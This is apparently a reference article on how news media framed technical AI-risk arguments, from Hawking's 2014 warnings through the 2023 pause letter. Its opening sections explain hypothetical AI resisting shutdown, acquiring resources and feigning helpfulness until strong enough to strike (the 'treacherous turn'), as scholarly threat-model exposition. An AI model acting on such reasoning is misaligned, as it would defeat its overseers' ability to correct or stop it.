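# How Mainstream Journalism Reported Technical Arguments About AI Risk Since 2014

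## The technical argument and what a news story can change in it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm their makers did not intend. One argument in the field holds that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal could do great damage, up to human extinction, without any hostility toward people. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned as early as 1960 that people had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine they cannot easily interrupt. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted him in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016. The argument reached a wide public in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* and several famous scientists issued warnings of their own. Newspapers, broadcasters and news sites have covered it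 ever since, and many of them have used killer robots and the *Terminator* films to do so.

### A goal with something missing

Misaligned optimization means that a system very competently pursues a goal that leaves out something people care about. To optimize is to search the available options for the one that scores highest on some measure, and the problem begins when people choose that measure.

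Suppose a factory and a town share ten units of water. The factory gets f units and the town gets t, so f + t = 10. The factory makes five units of product from each unit of water, for an output of 5f. The owners ask a program to divide the water so that output is as large as possible. Each unit moved from the town to the factory raises output by five, and the town's loss does not lower it. The program therefore gives the factory all the water, with f = 10 and t = 0, and output is 50. If the owners then require t to be at least 6, the best choice left is f = 4 and t = 6, and output falls to 20.

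The program is the same in both runs. It is not hostile to the town, and in the first run its calculation doesn't include the town's need for water. The harm comes from an omission by the owners, who may not notice it because the only figure they asked for is higher in the first run, at 50 against 20. A less capable program that split the water at random would have done less damage, leaving the town five units on average. The added condition protects only the town. If a farm draws on the same ten units and nobody mentions it, the program will meet the town's requirement, give the factory four units and leave the farm with none.

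Russell gave the general form of the argument in 2014, in a comment on the website Edge.org. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution very bad. In the first run of the water example, n is 2, k is 1 and the extreme value is zero. Russell compared the result to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas, whose wish for gold turned even his food to gold.

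The qualifier "often" matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that extremes are likely when a system drives the variables in its objective to unusual values, but less obviously so when those variables only have to reach plausible ones. If the owners had asked for an output of 20 and no more, the program would not have needed the town's six units.

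For objectives that do call for as much as possible, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They modelled a world with L attributes that people value, an objective that mentions only J of them, and limited resources, so that more of one attribute means less of another. If the optimization settles into a final state, every attribute outside the objective ends at its minimum. The proof uses the same reasoning as the water example. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources on a mentioned one and score higher, so the state would not be final.

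Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommendation feed as their illustration. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective. Total value rises at first, giving the designers every reason to be pleased, then levels off and drops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that, in theory, the system can go on producing value if people regularly revise the objective as the results come in.

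A current version of the argument covers goals that nobody wrote by hand. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine objectives that score a system on outcomes, including those learned from data such as human ratings. They set out conditions under which a fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough, while random or simple behavior stays safe. Their example of incompetence is an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might instead rearrange the world to suit that goal. They also note that most known cases of systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives have been benign, that designers can typically fix them, and that researchers disagree considerably about how likely a catastrophe is.

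### Why almost any goal would do

A town running out of water is a local disaster, and the townspeople can shut off the pump. To argue from this case to human extinction, Bostrom needed two further claims, which he made in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in *Superintelligence*.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Many people find the thesis absurd when they first hear it. One reader, commenting on Oxford University Press' online interview with its author, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, objected that no superhuman mind would set out to maximize paperclips, because that is not an intelligent goal. Bostrom had already argued in his paper that, even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational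 being, a system could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty grasps them. The objector would therefore have to show that skill at planning brings decent aims with it. But Bostrom claims only that intelligence and such goals can be combined, and the combination may still be unlikely.

The second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with nearly every final goal, so systems with very different goals will tend to take them. If the water program runs the pumps for ten days at 50 units of output a day, it produces 500 units. If the townspeople carry out a plan to switch it off after the third day, it produces only 150. For a program that can foresee this and act on it, any plan that keeps the pumps running is worth 350 units more. The program also has a reason to acquire more water, since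 an eleventh unit of water would add another five units of output.

When Bostrom or Russell writes that a system has reason to resist being switched off, he means only that plans in which it resists score higher. In Russell's example, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee would have an incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. The argument does not depend on the robot fearing death. Bostrom was wary even of the phrase "AI drives", which the researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for these tendencies, because it suggests a human-like inner urge. Most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

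Modest goals are not automatically safe either. Bostrom considered a system told to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still slightly raise its probability of success by repeatedly checking the count and acquiring more resources for the checks, as long as no other action scored higher and the checking sacrificed nothing that mattered to the goal.

He also listed conditions that weaken the thesis. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for a system that lacks the technology to do it easily, and a system that faces rivals of similar power has strategic problems that Bostrom admitted nobody yet understands well. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university reconstruction of the book's central argument, separately states another premise, that the system must have the cognitive and physical means to bring the earth's resources under its control. A sceptic can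 therefore accept the water example and still reject the conclusion by denying that any system will have such means or that people will be so slow to correct it.

The book itself offers more dramatic material. The excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* imagines a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the system is weak, its best available method is to be helpful and earn money. Once it is clever enough, it can do better by planting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. Bostrom named this pattern the "treacherous turn" and wrote that the system "strikes" when it is strong enough. The mechanism is still an incomplete goal, but Bostrom described it in the language of an ambush, which reporters could take directly from him.

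### Loss of control and autonomous weapons

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misaligned optimization is one possible cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with recovery either impossible or extremely costly. It says misalignment makes this more likely, but that expert opinion on the likelihood varies greatly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a wider definition based on whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists many possible sources, from deception to self-replication. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also says that people can lose control in many ways besides misalignment.

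An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Critics worry about people who use such weapons on purpose, about who answers for a wrongful killing, and about whether a machine should make that choice at all. These objections apply even if the weapon does exactly what its owner intended. The case against misaligned optimization applies even to a pump with a badly written objective. The two problems can overlap, since an army could give a weapon a badly specified goal, but the remedies differ: a treaty for autonomous weapons, and research on how to give machines goals that people can live with for misaligned optimization. Hawking, Russell and two physicists made the same distinction in their 2014 article *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, between who controls AI in the short term and whether anyone can control it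 in the long term.

Some critics think the distinction gets things backwards. In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay Russell was replying to on Edge.org, the computer scientist Lanier (2014) asked readers to imagine cheap printable drones that kill people. He argued that it makes no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or a program sends them out. In his view, the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that touches the physical world, and talk about AI distracts from the political work of controlling it. His argument is reasonable for the water example, where a hand-operated tap in the town would end the crisis. It applies less well when the physical means are ones society already depends on, such as pumps, power grids and payment systems, or when the means are people. Bostrom told Oxford University Press that a system with no body might get its way by manipulating humans.

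### What a frame does

A news story cannot cover all of this, so reporters and editors choose what to include and emphasize. Communication scholars call these choices framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), the standard source, describes it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. According to Entman, a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these.

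A frame's omissions matter as much as what it includes. Entman supports this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described a program as saving 200 of them, 72 percent of subjects chose it, compared with 22 percent when they described the identical program as letting 400 die.

Three frames matter most for AI risk. The killer-robot frame presents the risk as hostile machines, usually humanoid, attacking people. The Pandora's box frame presents a technology as running out of control toward disaster, and the social progress frame presents it as solving problems and improving lives. These last two come from research on science news in general, and *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) applies them to AI. The table shows how each frame would present the dry town, with Entman's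 four jobs as columns.

| Telling | Problem | Cause | Judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical argument | The town has no water | The owners left the town out of the objective | Carelessness with a powerful tool | Correct the objective and stay able to correct it again |
| Killer-robot frame | Machines are attacking the town | The machines' hostility | The machines are evil | Disarm or destroy them |
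| Pandora's box frame | A technology has escaped its makers | The technology's own momentum | The makers were arrogant | Halt it, or brace for the worst |
| Social progress frame | The factory made too little | An old way of sharing water | The program is a success | Use it more widely |

The last row can be factually accurate. If the factory and the town used to take five units each, output was 25, and the program doubled it. The Pandora's box row is closer to the technical argument than the killer-robot row because it needs no villain, but it leaves out the one fact that would help anyone prevent a repeat, which is that people wrote the objective and could have written it differently.

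Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because salience depends on what readers already believe. The same caution applies to later findings about AI coverage, so researchers have had to test those frames on readers directly.

### From a headline to a law

Influence on government is defined here as policy uptake, the entry of a concern into government business. It has four steps. The first is a mention, when an official names the concern in a speech or document. The second is an agenda item, when a parliament, cabinet or summit sets aside time for it. The third is spending, when a government founds an institution or funds research. The fourth is a binding rule.

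Each step from a mention to a binding rule takes more effort than the last, and a mention takes almost none. It is also easy to credit a policy to the wrong concern. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be a binding rule, but it would not address misaligned optimization, even if every newspaper had illustrated both subjects with the same image.

### The six-point comparison

To set a news story beside the paper, letter or book behind it, one needs to know what to look for. The six-point comparison is this reference's own tool for the purpose; it does not come from the research literature. It asks whether a story keeps:

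1. the human-set goal, meaning that people gave the system its objective;
2. the faulty specification, meaning that the objective left out something people value;
3. the absence of malice or consciousness;
4. danger without a robot body;
5. the uncertainty and timing that the source stated;
6. the remedy that the source asked for.

A story keeps a point if someone who read only that story could state the point afterwards. A story cannot lose a point that its source never made, which matters for very short public statements that name a danger without explaining how it would come about. The checklist measures only how closely a story follows its source. A reporter may have good reasons to doubt the source, and a story that quotes three sceptics can still keep all six points.

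Oxford University Press's interview gave Bostrom the space to make the points in full himself. He explained that most final goals are not evil in themselves, and that the hard part is finding one that is good for humanity and building it into the first superintelligence, which nobody yet knew how to do. On timing he answered "Nobody knows", and then cited a survey of experts whose median answer gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. Asked whether it would be like *Terminator*, he blamed a "good-story bias", saying that films need human heroes and a machine with one fatal flaw, so audiences never see the version in which nothing unusual happens until everyone is dead. He added that his concern had nothing in particular to do with robotics, but the pictures on the page, titled "Humanrobo" and "Futuristic man", undermine this fourth point.

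Russell's essay in Scientific American has a milder version of the same problem. The headline is about fearing supersmart robots, but in the second paragraph he dismisses Hollywood's armies of killer robots as "just silly." Much of the essay explains his remedy, which is the part a short news item can most easily leave out. Russell wants machines that aim to realize human values, start out uncertain what those values are, and learn about them by watching what people choose. A machine that is uncertain what people want can treat someone reaching for its off switch as evidence that it is about to do harm, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off. Russell thought there were "probably decades" to prepare.

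Both pieces gave the expert the whole page, which reporters on a deadline seldom can, but a reporter can do well in much less space. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), an article about Bostrom's book, opens by replacing the "evil robot overlord" with a superintelligence that just wants more paper clips. Its first two sentences preserve the third and fourth points, although "wants" still suggests a little human psychology.

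## Warnings by famous scientists and two open letters, 2014 to 2015

Chen had a whole book to work from, but most reporters who covered AI risk in 2014 and 2015 had only a short newspaper article, a few sentences from an interview, or a one-page open letter. These sources drew on famous names, though. The Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking had a part in all of them, and Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, signed both letters.

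### The *Transcendence* article and Hawking's interview

On 1 May 2014, The Independent published an article by Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Its headline began with "Stephen Hawking:", although the article had four authors. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) started with the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas. They wrote that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake in history."

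The four argued that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than the human brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had pointed out in 1965. They warned that such technology might outsmart financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would simply tell them to call on arrival, yet the four thought people were doing more or less that with AI. They complained that little serious research on the problem went on outside a few non-profit institutes, and asked what everyone could do now to improve the odds of a good outcome.

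The article covers three of the six points in the comparison, namely that AI could be dangerous without a robot body, that the forecast is uncertain and that the remedy is research. It leaves out that humans set the machine's goal, that they may specify it badly and that the machine could do harm without malice. As a result, it doesn't explain why a machine that could outsmart everyone would do any harm. Russell explained this the same year in a comment on Edge.org, but readers of The Independent had only the film as a guide.

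The Daily Mail's *Artificial intelligence 'could be the worst thing to happen to humanity'* (2014) keeps in its headline only the negative half of the four scientists' statement that AI could be the best or worst thing in history. The story reports Hawking's warning that the "rise of robots" may be disastrous for mankind, though the word "robot" does not occur in the scientists' article. It opens with a "sinister threat" brewing in Silicon Valley and AI "disguised" as something helpful, which suggests malice that the scientists had neither asserted nor ruled out. The Mail also mistakenly called Hawking, rather than Wilczek, a Nobel laureate.

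Other outlets stayed much closer to the text. The news site SpaceDaily quoted the passage on markets and leaders, kept the complaint about research and credited "the professors" in the plural. Some of the narrowing came from the scientists' allies. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, attributed the warning to Hawking without naming his co-authors. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, posted an extract from another version of the article, the Huffington Post's *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. The extract ends with the article's only sentence about such a treaty and omits the discussion that follows, about machines that nobody can control.

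Hawking gave a much shorter warning in December, when a BBC interviewer asked about the new software that helped him speak, which uses a basic form of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December 2014, reported his reply that primitive AI had proved very useful but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race." He said it would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded." This warning also doesn't mention a goal that leaves something out, and this time he proposed no remedy. He described a contest between species, which is a different idea from a program that harms people while meeting its target.

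The BBC balanced Hawking with Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to remain in charge for a "decently long time." Carpenter also admitted that nobody can know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them. This treated the uncertainty fairly, but an editor put the subheading "Rise of the robots" above a passage that doesn't mention robots. The London business paper City AM opened its version by saying Hawking had warned about "the robot revolution." The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* takes its last four words from the subtitle of the third *Terminator* film.

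Four days after the interview, Agence France-Presse (AFP) sent out a longer report. *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) opens with the "psychotic" computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the humanoids of *I, Robot* and the robot assassin of *The Terminator*. The rest is careful, drawing on seven experts who disagree, and it conveys the uncertainty better than Hawking's own remarks did. Bostrom told AFP that the threat was not immediate but that machine intelligence would eventually surpass the biological kind and bring "significant existential risks." Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, objected that Hawking had no data to back his opinion, and Tony Cohn of Leeds University thought full AI was many decades away.

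The AFP report does not explain the mechanism at all, although Bostrom had just published a book about it. The omission matters most at the end, where Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, says the biggest barrier to true AI is the motive of survival, which evolution hard-wired into people and which programmers would find very difficult to put into a machine. The instrumental convergence thesis directly answers this objection, because it implies that the water program has reason to keep the pumps running whether or not anyone has given it a will to live. Apart from those of Hawking, the report's pictures show welding machines at a Toyota plant and a police bomb-detection robot.

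An article could refer to films and still present the technical argument. In *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (2014), Dowe, a computer scientist writing for The Conversation, mentioned *Colossus*, *Westworld* and Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. He then described how systems could go out of control without consciousness or malice. In one of his scenarios, software transcribes a speech badly, a translation program makes it worse, and the result corrupts another machine's instructions. Dowe wanted scriptwriters and AI researchers to work out such scenarios together.

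### The January 2015 letter

About 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 4 January 2015 for a conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded the year before, hosted the conference and invited no reporters. On 11 January it released an open letter. The Cambridge research center CSER, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), counted over 70 initial signatories, including Russell and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Thousands more signed later.

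The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. It describes steady progress in AI research, expresses hope for an end to disease and poverty, and mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming any. It recommends expanded research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do," which is its only reference to the problem of faulty specification. The letter gives no timetable and does not mention extinction or robots. An attached document lists research topics and includes a section on much more capable systems.

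The BBC headed its story *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. This reverses the letter's proposal, since the signatories had asked for more research and pledged nothing. The story itself is better. It quotes the key clause and explains that AI in charge of infrastructure would need restraints in case the system broke down, a danger that involves no malice. It then repeats Hawking's December quotations under the subheading "Rampant AI". They are the most vivid lines on the page, so a reader could easily take them for part of the letter.

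Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, an article on the technology site CNET, with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind." Statt placed such a machine decades away and quoted the letter accurately, but added that experts were preparing for "when -- not if" machines become smarter than people. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its Q&A that nobody knew when, "or even if", machines would match people at every mental task. Most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico meeting put the odds of this happening this century above 50 percent.

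A few other stories show how much depended on small choices of wording:

- AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) has no film and no robot. Among the concerns it lists is that people could lose control of AI systems, which would then stop acting in line with what humans want. That is as close as any of this coverage came to the technical argument. AFP found the concern in the letter, though it belongs to the attached document.
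- The ITPro story *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* has an equally sober headline, but its writer reported a call to make intelligent robots "do just what we tell them to." The signatories had written "what we want". The difference is the whole problem, because the water program did just what its owners told it.
- On the site IFLScience, Luntz (2015), in *Scientists and Engineers Warn Of The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence*, quoted a long passage from the letter and reported Musk's worry about machines whose priorities differ from humanity's. The caption of the picture at the top has leading thinkers wanting to act now "to prevent the creation of terminators."

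Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) harshly criticized this coverage. It accused the BBC and CNET of twisting a "bloodless" document into a horror story without interviewing anyone who had worked on it. It argued that they had relied on cut-and-paste reporting, with stock quotations from Hawking and Musk for context, and that many journalists were "lying to you."

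Two insiders supported the complaint. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, said it was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems. He said the popular press always went for superintelligence and "AI taking over", which was "not that big of a worry for us." Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about those subjects. She had hoped the letter would show AI researchers as responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

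Selman said that people often give AI systems "fairly high level goals", and he thought it reasonable for researchers to work on keeping the systems from reaching those goals in ways that nobody could have foreseen. Popular Science presented this nearer-term problem as the sensible alternative to the fear of superintelligence, but both concerns are about misaligned optimization and differ in how capable the system is. Selman mainly disagreed with the belief that a system could suddenly become enormously smarter if given more computing power. He thought that researchers with 20 or 30 years' experience understood better than newcomers how quickly problems grow with scale.

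Musk undermined that argument on 15 January, when he announced a gift of 10 million dollars for research on keeping AI beneficial, which the institute would distribute as grants. In his video, he spoke of outcomes from which human civilization might never recover. In an update to the Popular Science article, the writer admitted having either "underplayed" the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence or underestimated Musk's panic.

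Half of the critique still holds after the update. The BBC headline was wrong, and the letter did not mention doomsday. But the press had not invented the fear. One of the most prominent signatories held it, and the institute that wrote the letter described its purpose as reducing existential risks. Reporters who looked at the people behind the letter found a real concern, but they wrongly attributed it to the letter itself. The institute did not disown the coverage either. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), a notice on its website, lists the BBC, CNET and Popular Science as sample coverage.

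### The July 2015 letter on weapons

In the institute's next letter, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons. They presented it on 28 July 2015 at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, collected the resulting stories for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. His *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles in about 40 languages, 594 of them in English.

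Pattillo's totals include republished copies as well as originals, so reporters probably wrote far fewer than 594 separate English stories. One CNN Money story appeared at more than 50 other outlets, most of them local television stations. The list also includes articles about a question-and-answer session that Hawking was about to hold on Reddit. One of these, headlined "Stephen Hawking warns against rise of AI machines", ran in 19 Canadian newspapers.

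Pattillo did not sort the headlines by wording, so the counts here are our own. The first 100 English entries, leaving out copies, date from 24 to 28 July. Of these headlines, 39 contain "killer robot", 22 contain "weapons" and 20 contain "arms race". "Terminator" and "take over" appear once each. Nine of the 100 stories are about the Reddit session. Nearly all 100 entries are quick news items from the first two days, so the counts don't show how later commentary described the letter.

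No headline among the 100 contains both "killer robot" and "weapons". Editors evidently treated the two as alternative names for the same thing, and used "killer robot", the more dramatic one, almost twice as often. They did not coin the term, which is in the campaign's name and was also used by researchers. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI who had signed the January letter, wrote an article for The Conversation headlined "Open letter: we must stop killer robots before they are built", and four other outlets republished it. Researchers later tested whether the label affects opinion.

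Only part of the six-point comparison applies to the July letter. Its signatories feared that armies would deliberately build autonomous weapons and start an arms race, not that a machine would have a badly chosen goal. Several headlines quote their phrase for the result, "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the cheap Soviet rifle. The press did well at reporting the remedy, which is easy to fit in a headline, and 35 of the 100 headlines mention a ban. After the January letter, by contrast, the BBC had reported the opposite of what the signatories wanted.

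Roughly one in ten headlines presented autonomous weapons as a threat to everybody or as machines rising up. LiveScience wrote "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over, Stephen Hawking & Elon Musk Say", and The Register wrote "ROBOTS will KILL US ALL". In a single headline, the technology site HotHardware described Hawking, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as fighting "Against Skynet" and backing a weapons ban. The ban the signatories wanted could stop an army from fielding such weapons, but it would do nothing about machines that had escaped everyone's control.

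Old quotations helped the two subjects to merge. On 28 July the news site NH Voice ran stories headed "Scientists warn against development and use of autonomous weapons" and "Development of Killer Robots could spell the end of Mankind". The second headline adapts Hawking's sentence from December, replacing full AI with killer robots. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that Hawking would use his Reddit session "to promote call to ban killer robots". His answers on AI came out in October, and none of those reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) mentioned weapons.

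Headlines also sometimes became more sensational when other outlets republished a story. National Public Radio in the United States headed its report "Researchers Warn Against 'Autonomous Weapons' Arms Race". Judging by the web addresses in Pattillo's list, five of its member stations ran the same story under a headline about killer robots that could destroy humanity. The Associated Press titled its story "Scientists worry about arms race in artificial intelligence". Several Canadian outlets changed this to an arms race "in killer robots", and a trade publication changed it to a call to say no to Skynet.

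### Names, wire copy and films

Of the 100 headlines, 72 name Hawking or Musk. Almost the only researcher in the field they name is the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, in two listings for BBC interviews. Popular Science blamed harried reporters for this, and haste surely contributed. But the institutes had sought out famous supporters. CSER listed Hawking and Musk as advisers, and Hawking also sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific board. A Scientific American columnist traced the warnings by Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates back to Tegmark's initiative. An unknown professor's letter about research priorities would hardly have reached the BBC. The drawback of this attention was that reporters already had alarming quotations from the same men and could add them to coverage of any new document.

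News agencies spread good and bad reporting alike. AFP sent its sober January report and its July story, "Tech leaders warn over 'killer robots'", through the same network, and dozens of outlets from Kenya to New Zealand printed the July story. One agency editor's wording could therefore matter more than the wording of fifty local reporters, except where local editors rewrote the headline.

Both sides cited films. Hawking and his co-authors opened with *Transcendence*, and Dowe listed Skynet. *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, an AI researcher's article in The Conversation about the January letter, went through *2001*, *Robocop*, *Terminator*, *Her* and *Transcendence* before concluding that any such threat was some way off. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* objects at length to the Daily Mail's "rise of robots"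 headline and to the armed robots usually pictured with such stories. It argues that these headlines combine three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots. Yet the same page lists autonomous weapons as the first of two ways AI could become dangerous, calling them "killer robots" and "Slaughterbots", and its reading list recommends an e-book for a more plausible "Terminator" scenario. A hurried reader could confuse these weapons with the risk that the headlines misrepresent.

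How much of the technical argument the press left out also depended on how much of it the sources had included. The table shows which of the six points appear in each of three texts discussed above and in Hawking's Reddit answers. It omits the July letter because that concerned weapons.

| Point | May 2014 article | December 2014 interview | January 2015 letter | October 2015 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
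| Human-set goal | No | No | Implied | Yes |
| Faulty specification | No | No | One clause | Yes |
| Absence of malice | No | No | No | Yes |
| Danger without a robot body | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uncertainty and timing | Yes | Only "could" | No | Yes |
| Remedy | More research | None | More research | More research |

The Reddit answers are the exception in the table because a teacher of AI asked the right question. The teacher described having "The Terminator Conversation" with every class, and suggested that a real system has no motives and merely optimizes a function "that we ourselves wrote and designed." Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He explained that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project can flood an anthill without hating ants, and that people should avoid ending up in the ants'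 position. A biologist then objected that he seemed to imagine AI as a rival species. Hawking conceded that designed machines need not have the goals of evolved creatures, but answered that an extremely intelligent one would probably try to survive and gather resources as a step toward whatever goal it had. He no longer relied on the evolutionary contest he had described in his BBC interview, and his answer gave the reply to Tucker that was missing from AFP's report.

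The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* story on the session has a headline as frightening as any from 2014, warning that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever". But the article explains that computers could become so competent that they kill people by accident, and it quotes Hawking's line about malice and competence. This is only one story, from the newspaper that had printed the *Transcendence* article the year before. Its reporter could convey the argument with no more space or expertise than the Daily Mail's had, because Hawking had put it in a sentence that could be quoted.

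## The extinction warnings of 2023

Another large wave of coverage began in March 2023, and many of the people warning about AI had built it themselves. The American company OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March, so readers could try the technology. Newspapers reported four warnings between the end of March and the end of May, and in June they reported an alarming figure from a British government adviser.

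### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, which had published both letters of 2015, dated its new one 22 March and released it a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It presented the risks as four questions, about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization."

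The body of the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not explain how people would lose control. Its only reference to the subject was the word "aligned", sixth in a list of eight qualities that AI systems ought to have. The explanation was in the dozen works cited in the first footnote, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Russell.

Reporters covered the proposed remedy much better than they had in January 2015. The BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* gives the pause's six-month length, its GPT-4 threshold and the fallback of a government moratorium. It introduces the question about nonhuman minds with "More speculatively", and contrasts the views of Russell, who had signed, with those of the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought the letter ignored harms that AI was already doing. The BBC also looked up an OpenAI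 blog post that the signatories had cited, and quoted its warning that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what a human mind can.) However, the story did not explain the key word, "misaligned".

Other reports included less of the technical argument. KSL's *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, republished from Reuters, describes the danger as economic and political disruption. The headline of Kelly's (2023) CNN story, *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*, describes the AI race as "out of control". The signatories had used that phrase about the competition between laboratories, so the headline is accurate. They had also written of digital minds that "not even their creators" can reliably control, so reporters who chose the Pandora's box frame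 were following the source.

All three headlines put Musk first, though Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award, had also signed. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk did not help draft the letter.

In a second Reuters story, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, dated 31 March, four researchers whose work appears in the letter's footnote objected to the letter. One of them, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had argued that AI already in use could worsen the risks of nuclear war and climate change without ever reaching human-level intelligence. She complained that other serious risks "don't receive the same kind of Hollywood-level attention." Tegmark replied that citing researchers meant only that they supported the sentence in question. The story was useful because it showed readers that the footnote contained two quite different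 arguments about danger, although it explained only Dori-Hacohen's.

### An article in TIME and a question at the White House

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been writing about this risk for two decades. On 29 March he wrote in TIME that he had not signed the letter because it was "asking for too little". He thought that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die.

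Unlike the signatories, he gave his reasons. He argued that without new science, people would probably build a system that neither does what they want nor cares about them. "The AI does not love you, nor does it hate you," he wrote, and it could use the atoms in human bodies for something else. He said the danger came from systems that "optimize hard", whether or not they were conscious. Such a system would not need a robot body, he argued, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers send by email.

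In the article, Yudkowsky therefore makes the third and fourth points of the six-point comparison plainly, but he is weaker on the first two. He never says that people give the system an objective and leave something out of it, and a newcomer would have to work that out from "optimize hard". He also supplies material for a quite different story when he tells readers to picture a "hostile superhuman AI" as an alien civilization thinking at millions of times human speed, and when he calls for governments to be willing to bomb an illegal data center.

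The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the article at the White House. According to The American Presidency Project's transcript, he told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert had said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die," and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed. Doocy had left out the words "most likely" and the condition that somebody first builds a superhuman system. He then asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become "self-aware", which Yudkowsky had called irrelevant to the danger. Doocy may still have taken the idea from the article, because Yudkowsky spends three paragraphs on the separate question of whether people might be creating conscious machines without knowing it.

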